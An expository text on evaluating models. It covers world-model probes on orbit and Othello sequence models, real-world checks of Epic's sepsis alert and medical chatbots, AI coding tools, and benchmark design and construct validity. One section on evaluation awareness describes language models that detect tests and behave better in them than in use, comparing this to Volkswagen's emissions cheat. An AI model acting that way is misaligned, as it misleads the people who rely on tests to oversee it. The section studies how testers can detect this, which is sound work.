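Developers can also train a force field on experimental results, which can make it more accurate than the quantum calculations alone would allow. The force field is then fitted to those measurements too, so developers need to test it against others. Behler and colleagues recommend occasional blind challenges in which teams submit predictions before they know the experimental results. These challenges are expensive, especially if the organisers have to make new measurements, and researchers have only begun to hold them.

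## Sequence models tested for the law behind their data

Developers fit a force field to forces and then test it on motion. Other researchers have done the reverse, training a model on motion and testing whether it has learned the forces. They want to know whether a model that accurately predicts a system's next states has also learned the law that generates them.

The history of astronomy shows why the two can differ. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

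F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For a single planet, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give the same orbit, so accurate predictions of the orbit can't show which one a model has learned. Newton's law also covers falling objects and the paths of spacecraft, which Kepler's ellipses alone do not.

### A model of orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The model received only their positions at regular intervals, without masses or forces, and learned to predict the next position. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, like a word in a language model.

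The model was accurate on solar systems it had not seen. Its average squared error was lower than that of a baseline that assumes a planet stays where it is, by a factor of about 6,000 for predictions one step ahead and 1,000 for predictions 100 steps ahead.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. The model predicted the force at the other points poorly. As a control, they gave the true masses, relative positions and velocities to a very simple method, which predicts the force at a point from the two most similar labelled points. This "oracle" predicted the forces well, so the labels were enough for a method that used the right variables.

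### Five formulas for gravity

In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 9,000 systems of one star and one planet and tested it on 1,000 others. They made the test fairly easy by including two labelled points from every test system and testing only points similar to the training ones. They then used PySR to search for a short formula matching the model's predicted forces, and repeated the search on five random samples of predictions, which they called galaxies.

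| Sample | Formula recovered from the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| Newton's law, for comparison | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 leave out distance. Their values also stay between 0.54 and 1, so the force varies by less than a factor of two. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance divides the force by four. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, they recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

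Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are good evidence that its force predictions are wrong, but weaker evidence that it uses several laws. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model. If no short formula fits its predictions well, small differences between samples can change which formula fits best. The oracle's results show that the search works on accurate predictions, but not that it is stable on inaccurate ones.

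### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, because a model could fail to predict force and still have learned something about the system. A few examples always fit many rules, so every learning method has to favour some rules over others, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. This preference is the method's inductive bias. A model that has learned which features of a system matter should favour rules that depend only on those features.

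The probe has four steps:

1. The tester postulates a law, which assigns every input to a true state. In a board game, the input is the list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. The tester gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, and builds a small dataset from some of the inputs and their labels.
3. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the model on this dataset and records its predictions for other inputs.
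4. The tester repeats steps 2 and 3 with new labels. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

Two scores summarise the predictions:

same-state score = share of pairs in the same state that get the same prediction

different-state score = share of pairs in different states that get different predictions

The probe does not check whether predictions are correct, because a state that is missing from the small dataset could have either label.

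### Two states and four inputs

Suppose inputs a and b lead to state 1, and c and d lead to state 2. The model sees only the labels of a and d. There are four equally likely ways to label the two states. The second column below shows the predictions when state 1 is labelled 0 and state 2 is labelled 1. The scores are averages over all four labellings.

| What the fine-tuned model does | Predictions for a, b, c, d | Same-state score | Different-state score |
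|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the true state | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Follows a surface feature that a shares with c, and b with d | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gives every input the label of a | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | Any | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, a and b get the same prediction only when the two states have the same label, which is half the time. Of the four different-state pairs, a with c and b with d always get the same prediction. The other two get different predictions half the time, so the average rate of different predictions across the four pairs is 0.25.

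The probe can tell the first two models apart, which training loss can't do because both models fit the two labelled examples perfectly. A tester needs both the same-state and different-state scores, because a model that always gives the same answer has a perfect same-state score, and a model that guesses at random has the same different-state score as one that follows the true state. That different-state score is only 0.5 because the two states share a label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

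For orbits, the state is a set of continuous quantities, so the researchers used random linear functions of the state as labels. They checked whether the model's predictions for two inputs were close whenever the oracle's were. Often they were not, and the model also gave similar predictions for very different states. A model trained on simpler systems of two bodies with similar masses also did poorly.

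### A line and a board game

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to two other systems with known states. In the lattice problem, an agent on a line of up to five positions steps left, steps right or stays put. In Othello, two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board, and each move can flip tiles already there. The researchers trained five kinds of network to predict the next move from the earlier ones. All except the transformer process a sequence one step at a time, updating a summary of the earlier steps.

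| Network | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer, no training on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The lattice scores are for five positions. With fewer positions, the scores were higher.

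In Othello, each trained network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time, yet none consistently treated two move sequences alike when they led to the same board. Training on Othello games did not raise the transformer's scores. In the lattice problem, every top prediction was legal, but this is a weak test because staying put is always legal.

The networks seem to have grouped boards partly by their legal next moves. The transformer's different-state score was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some tiles wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The networks had been trained to predict moves, and the full board was a held-out property.

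### Probe scores and later transfer

A low probe score matters in practice if it predicts poor performance on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks on three questions about the board, such as which colour has more tiles. Training on games helped all five networks on all three questions. It raised the transformer's accuracy on the tile question from 75.4% to 95.6%.

The researchers summarise the probe as a ratio, the same-state score divided by (1 − the different-state score), and report that networks with better probe results transfer better. But they give the correlations without their signs. The correlations between this ratio and accuracy on the three questions, calculated from their tables, are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse.

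An untrained RNN causes much of the negative correlation between the ratio and accuracy. Its predictions were close to random, which gave it a different-state score of 0.99 and a ratio of about 23. No other network had a ratio above 5. The untrained RNN also had the lowest accuracy on two of the questions and nearly the lowest on the third. Without it, the correlations are still negative, between −0.4 and −0.6. The same-state score alone rises with accuracy across the ten networks, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.8, so it may be a useful guide to transfer, unlike the published ratio.

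### Changing how the orbit model learns

In their February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attribute the orbit model's failure to three design choices.

The first is the use of tokens. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for opposite ends of the solar system, so the model has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the released model and looked for a direction in its token values that matched the true coordinate. The best one had an R² of 0.86. A circular orbit, translated into these values, became a blurred cloud, and a model that can't locate a planet precisely can't calculate its distance from the star. In small experiments with V bins and D training tokens, the quality of the map followed

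1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Using the coordinates directly as numbers avoids this problem, but when the model predicts from its own earlier predictions, small errors grow until the planet falls into the star or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had found that continuous coordinates worked less well. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from small errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than tokens for every amount of data tested.

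The third choice is how many past positions the model can use. In Newtonian mechanics, two are enough if the force is known:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

For example, in a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star with GM = 1 (the gravitational constant times the star's mass), the acceleration is 1, so with a time step of 0.2 the last term is 0.04. A model that ignored the force would be off by that distance after one step. A model given only two positions has to work out this term, but one given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse and follow it.

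Liu and colleagues tested this with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal values, with weights fitted to match a known quantity. Fitting the probe does not change the network.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with the longer context also made more accurate long forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the two by prediction error would therefore have kept the one that represented force less precisely.

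### What the reply leaves open

The reply shows that the original failure was not caused by an inherent limit of transformers or of learning by prediction. It also supports the original warning, because Liu and colleagues' most accurate model represented ellipses better than forces.

Their solution depends on every star in their data having the same mass, which also means they did not test whether the model had learned how force depends on mass. In the original data, star masses ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's, and over that range the last term in the example would vary from 0.02 to 0.2. A model would need at least three positions to estimate the star's pull and find the right value, so a context of two could not work on the original data.

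Liu and colleagues chose a context length of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Someone studying a system with unknown laws would not know which length to choose. Liu and colleagues also did not run the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether their short-context model would use force when learning a new task.

### Fine-tuning can change the answer

The two original force tests and the inductive bias probe all use fine-tuning, which changes the model under test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbital experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force, using 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

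| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 |

The model therefore contained much of the information about force even without the changes that Liu and colleagues recommend. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, so the information was far from exact. Full fine-tuning weakened the model's internal representation of speed and distance but not of mass.

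Internò and colleagues attribute the damage partly to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This plausibly explains the result on our solar system, but not the failure on the larger test, for which Vafa and colleagues sampled stars of many masses. If the linear probe was fitted to more varied systems than the fine-tuned model was, the table also overstates the effect of the method.

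Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova poorly. A linear probe's estimates of the explosion's internal energy had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. The fine-tuning had probably taught the networks the quantity that it was meant only to detect.

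The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of examples per dataset from 10 to 500, the transformer's same-state score on Othello fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its different-state score rose from 0.36 to 0.85. A pair of scores therefore reflects both the model and the fine-tuning procedure.

### The postulated law and the synthetic tasks

The probe also tests for one particular description of the state, although another may contain the same information. For example, a model that had learned the radius r and period T of a circular orbit would have enough information to calculate the acceleration, 4π²r/T². But the probe's tasks for orbits were linear functions of position, velocity and mass, so this model would have to learn the conversion from 100 examples. It could score badly despite having learned a coherent and accurate description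 of orbits.

In Othello, the scores depend only on whether two boards are identical, so it does not matter how a network represents them. The random labels cause a different problem, because two boards that differ by one tile get unrelated labels, whereas most useful questions about a board have similar answers for similar boards. A network that represented the board perfectly but tended to learn rules that treat similar boards alike would often give both boards the same prediction, which would lower its different-state score. The same-state score avoids this problem, because two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same prediction under any rule that depends only on the board.

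Other researchers have found that Othello networks represent the board internally. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original finding, which came from a model trained only on lists of moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. These results are compatible with the low probe scores, because a network can contain information that it does not use when it learns a new task.

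A network may not even use that information for its original predictions. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026), a study of models that predict the effects of a robot's actions, found that a linear probe could read some quantities the forecasts did not depend on and could not read some that they did. A tester could check whether an orbit model uses force by changing the internal values that represent force and seeing whether the predicted path bends by the right amount. This test requires no fine-tuning or new training labels, but the tester still has to know which law to look for.

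## What happens when systems are put to use

In all the tests described so far, researchers chose the cases and the scoring. Once a system is in use, its users supply the cases, in whatever proportions they arise. Users also decide what to do with the output, and they care about outcomes that no benchmark scored. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether a model gets patients treated sooner, which accuracy scores don't measure.

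Unlike a good test, records of use usually have no control group, so nobody knows what would have happened without the system. The records may also leave out what the user saw or did, and they don't include failures that nobody notices. If users report one failure in 100, 20 reports represent 2,000 failures, and a reminder to report problems could double the number of reports without any change in the system.

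### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients.

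Wong and colleagues studied hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 and measured an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They also counted alerts at a score of 6 or more. Some of the counts below follow from theirs by subtraction.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
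| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Alerts in a random 18% of stays would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model did better than chance, but not by much. About one alert in eight was correct.

Doctors had already recognised many of the 843 cases that the model caught, and only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time. A hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert could have sped up. An accuracy score for the model alone can't measure this benefit, which depends on what the doctors were already doing.

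### Why the developer's figure was higher

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI), attributes the difference to the definition of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by detecting sepsis that a doctor has already spotted.

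Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. The problem was construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. Testing the model on new patients would not have exposed this problem if the results were still scored against the same billing codes.

The Michigan study changed both the definition and the hospital, so it can't show how much of the drop came from each. The hospital does affect performance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the model found AUCs from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a later multi-hospital study, which found worse results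 in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Epic said that by August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

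Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. At each site, they set the alert threshold so that the new version caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
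| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUCs were consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. However, a hospital can't simply copy another's settings. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have detected far fewer than 60% of the cases.

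The last row qualifies the others. Without a blood count, the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour but had no blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases rather than 60%.

### When an alert changes the outcome

Doctors who act on an alert can change the outcome by which researchers later judge the model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such actions confounding medical interventions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop a complication without treatment, and doctors respond to the alerts with treatment that prevents half of these complications. Only 20 complications will be recorded, so the model's precision will appear to be 20% instead of 40%. *There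 is no such thing as a validated prediction model* makes a similar point about models that identify high-risk patients for treatment.

Using an alert can also make it look more accurate than it is. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Suppose that 20 of 100 flagged patients would have met the sepsis criteria without the alert, and that the alert prompts doctors to order both for ten others whose organs are failing for another reason. The records will then show 30 cases of sepsis instead of 20. Patients with sepsis whom nobody treated would not have counted as cases, so missing them would not have lowered the model's measured accuracy.

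Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They offer two reasons to think the effect was small. The rate of sepsis at the four sites stayed close to its historical level, and all four had already used alerts from the old version. Running both versions without showing anyone the scores would have been better, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. The study was also not designed to show whether the alerts reduce deaths. That would require comparing similar patients with and without alerts, ideally assigned at random.

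### Medical advice from a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised comparison for a different use. They gave 1,298 UK adults written cases, such as that of a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

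The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each group completed 600 cases. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
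| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with a model. If a third of the participants with a model named one, for example, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose the right course of action. Overall, 43% of those choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

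The models tested alone had an easier task than the models in conversation, because they received a complete description written by doctors. Their scores therefore overstate what they could do for someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter. The comparison with the control group doesn't have this weakness, and it shows no sign that the models helped.

### Where the exchange broke down

The first three rows of the table show that, on average, the success rate fell by 26 points between the model alone and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer.

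Part of the first loss came from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that participants began 16 of them with only part of the relevant information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

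The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

A trial with over a thousand people is expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted its results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. These scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did, and in several cases a score above 80% corresponded to a participant success rate below 20%.

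They also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, nearly twice the human rate, and their results varied much less than people's. They did not do better at naming conditions on the cases where people did better, but with only ten cases per model, the study could have missed a moderate relation.

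The participants were not ill, and the cases involved common conditions. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people using them will make better decisions. A model that asks better questions and recommends one clear action might avoid both losses. Finding out would require a new trial, because neither the exam questions nor the simulated patients predicted the results of this one.

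### More code and slightly more software

A system can also improve one real outcome without improving the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They studied three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows how much a developer's output is estimated to change after adopting all three.

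| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The same tools therefore raised output by 180% measured in commits and by 30% measured in releases. For a company that paid for the tools to release more software, the number of commits would greatly overstate the benefit. Some of the extra commits may not represent extra work, since an agent could split the same change into smaller commits.

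Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, so more code is of limited use without more of their time. In their model, if the amount of code grows without limit while human effort stays fixed, the output of the next stage can grow at most by a factor of

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is the percentage by which that stage's output rises when the amount of code rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily code can replace human effort. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes the exponent −1/3. If θ is 0.5, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

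The study had no randomised control group. Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption, which makes a large bias less likely but does not rule it out. Such bias would probably raise several of the measures together, so it is a poor explanation for the difference between commits and releases.

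The number of releases is weak evidence of whether anyone uses the software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any. These figures cover whole marketplaces rather than the developers in the study, so they do not directly measure the tools' effect. They also leave out software that companies write for themselves. Total use may have stayed flat because the extra apps are poor or because people need time to find new ones, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

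### A collection of failures

Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that such gaps between benchmark scores and usefulness are systematic. They collected cases from education, software, healthcare and law, and describe three types of failure. Besides distributional concealment, the masking of failures in particular groups, they name two others:

- Proxy displacement occurs when people treat an easily measured quantity as if it were the thing they care about. In one case, an algorithm predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.
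- Temporal collapse occurs when people mistake good results in the short term for a lasting benefit. Students may hand in better work with an AI tool and be no better at the task without it.

The three types are a useful checklist. Demirer and colleagues' results show how commits could become a misleading proxy for finished software. Neither that study nor the medical trial tested for temporal collapse, which would require measuring people's skills again after they stopped using the tools.

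The cases are weaker as evidence that such failures are common. Mondal and Bhardwaj do not say how they chose the cases, and they include no successes for comparison. Someone could find 28 failures among 1,000 deployed systems whether 3% of the systems had failed or 90%. The paper also gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places, and its summary assigns only 20 of the 28 listed cases to a type of failure.

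The cases also vary in quality. One concerns false alarms from heart monitors, although the paper is about generative AI. In another, the paper infers from general research on memory that AI summaries plausibly harm learning, but does not measure their effect. The entry on Epic's first sepsis model says that external validation found a high or reasonable AUC, but the 2021 study it cites found the opposite. Elsewhere the paper says that the model wrongly alerted on 18% of patients, but that figure includes correct alerts. The model alerted wrongly in about 16% of stays.

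Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a remedy that does not depend on how common the failures are. They define a system's utility as the change it makes in what a person can do, and they recommend comparing people alone, the system alone, and the two together. The medical trial tested all three, and the models would have looked ready for use if it had tested them only on their own.

### Models that recognise a test

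Language models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A test may contain clues such as invented company names or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. If a model behaves differently when it detects such clues, its behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model could learn to behave better in tests than in use without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that resemble tests.

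A simple formula shows what the size of the error depends on:

rate in the test − rate in use = (p − q) × (a − b)

Suppose a model treats 80% of test cases and 10% of ordinary cases as tests. It misbehaves in 1% of the cases it treats as tests and in 10% of the others. It will then misbehave in 2.8% of test cases but in 9.1% of ordinary ones. Running more test cases of the same kind would only measure the 2.8% more precisely.

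The error disappears if the model can't distinguish the two kinds of case (p = q) or if its behaviour doesn't depend on the difference (a = b). Testers can get closer to the first condition by building tests from records of real use. They can then train a classifier to separate the test cases from real ones, as Ben-David and colleagues did to measure the distance between two distributions. If the classifier succeeds, the model may be able to distinguish them too.

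To check the second condition, testers can run the same cases with and without the clues and compare the model's behaviour. They can also count how often its written reasoning mentions a test, but a low count is weak evidence that the clues had no effect, because a model can respond to a clue without mentioning it. Records of ordinary use avoid this problem as long as the model does not mistake ordinary cases for tests, but they again lack controls and leave out failures that nobody reported.

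## How a multi-metric evaluation is designed

Hospitals wanted to know whether sepsis alerts would get patients treated sooner, but the figure they had measured agreement with billing codes. A better evaluation starts from the decision it has to inform and works towards the data and the formulas. A tester who starts from the available data tends to measure whatever those data contain. The steps, in order, are:

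1. State the decision.
2. List the properties that matter to it.
3. Choose a metric for each property.
4. Choose the test distributions.
5. Reserve the test data before development.
6. Fix the conditions of measurement.
7. State the uncertainty and what is missing.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) is a well-documented attempt to do most of this on a large scale. It compares 30 language models from 12 organisations. Those models are long out of date, but anyone who designs an evaluation today faces the same choices.

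### The decision and the properties

Suppose a bank wants a language model to sort customers' messages by subject and pass the third it is least sure about to staff. The bank may choose one of several models or reject them all, so it needs pass marks as well as a ranking. It should write down the pass marks before it sees any results.

| What the bank needs | Metric | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sorting | Accuracy on the two thirds of messages the model is most confident about | 90% |
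| No badly served group | The same accuracy for the worst-served group of customers | 85% |
| Tolerance of typing errors | Share of messages the model sorts correctly in every misspelt version | 80% |
| Speed | Share of messages sorted within two seconds | 99% |

HELM's developers had no single decision to inform, so they took their list of properties from the topics that AI conferences cover. They found 32, including accuracy, privacy and emotional intelligence, and kept the seven that anyone could measure by sending text to a model and reading its output, without knowing how the model was built or where it would be used. Those seven were accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

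This rule allowed Liang and colleagues to compare models whose developers kept the details secret. It also selects properties by how easy they are to measure rather than how important they are. It excluded privacy and security, which a bank would care about. Publishing the full list at least lets readers see what the evaluation leaves out.

Liang and colleagues advise users to choose the tests and metrics relevant to them before reading the results. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall and won more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons, but it scored 40.8% on one small classification task where several other models scored 97.5%. These models may have scored the same only because they always gave the most common answer, so a user would have to read their answers before choosing one of those models.

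### A metric for each property

HELM has 16 core scenarios, each combining a task, a kind of text and a language. Nine are question answering, two are search, two are summarisation, and the other three are sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection and a mixed set of classification tasks. Earlier benchmarks usually measured accuracy on most data sets and used separate ones for other properties, such as toxicity. Liang and colleagues tried to measure all seven properties on every scenario, so that readers could see trade-offs between properties on the same cases.

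The evaluation covers 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric, or 87.5%. Eight of the 14 gaps are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model writes no text to examine. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarisation scenarios. Filling every gap would have added some numbers without a clear meaning.

A single property can have many possible formulas. To measure gender bias in a model's writing, Liang and colleagues counted words. If the text contains five male terms and two female ones, the score is

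½ × (|5/7 − ½| + |2/7 − ½|) = 0.21

An even split between genders scores 0, and text about one gender only scores 0.5. The formula is easy to apply to any text, but an accurate report on a men's football match would score poorly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of their bias measures was largely unverified.

Standard metrics can also be misleading. Many researchers score a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. Bommasani, Liang and Lee report in *Language Models are Changing AI* that human judges rated the reference summaries in two standard data sets below summaries written by language models. Models fine-tuned on those data sets scored well on word overlap, but the judges preferred summaries from models that had seen only a few examples, so choosing by word overlap would have meant picking the worse summariser.

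### Construct validity

Word overlap was a poor measure of a summary's quality, which is a problem of construct validity. A claim such as "this model reasons well" depends on what the tester means by reasoning, which task represents it, and how the tester scores the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how the creators of language-model benchmarks handle these choices. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts assessed the 445 benchmark papers that met their criteria.

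| Practice | Share of the benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Concepts whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness, accounted for 47.8% of the definitions. The last row measures whether papers present evidence of validity, but a test may be valid without that evidence or invalid despite it. The assessments also involved judgement. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

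In their review, Bean, Kearns and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. Its creators say it is useful for studying informal reasoning. Solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model could fail because it multiplies badly. A tester can separate these causes by testing arithmetic alone or by letting the model answer with an expression that a program evaluates. Bean, Kearns and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but find it less clear that doing well at school mathematics shows "logical reasoning".

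Scores from several benchmarks provide another check. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same ability agree with one another, and *discriminant validity* means that they agree less with tests of other abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes both with a latent factor model, which treats each benchmark score as partly the product of an ability that nobody can observe directly. In the simplest version,

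score = loading × ability + a part specific to the benchmark

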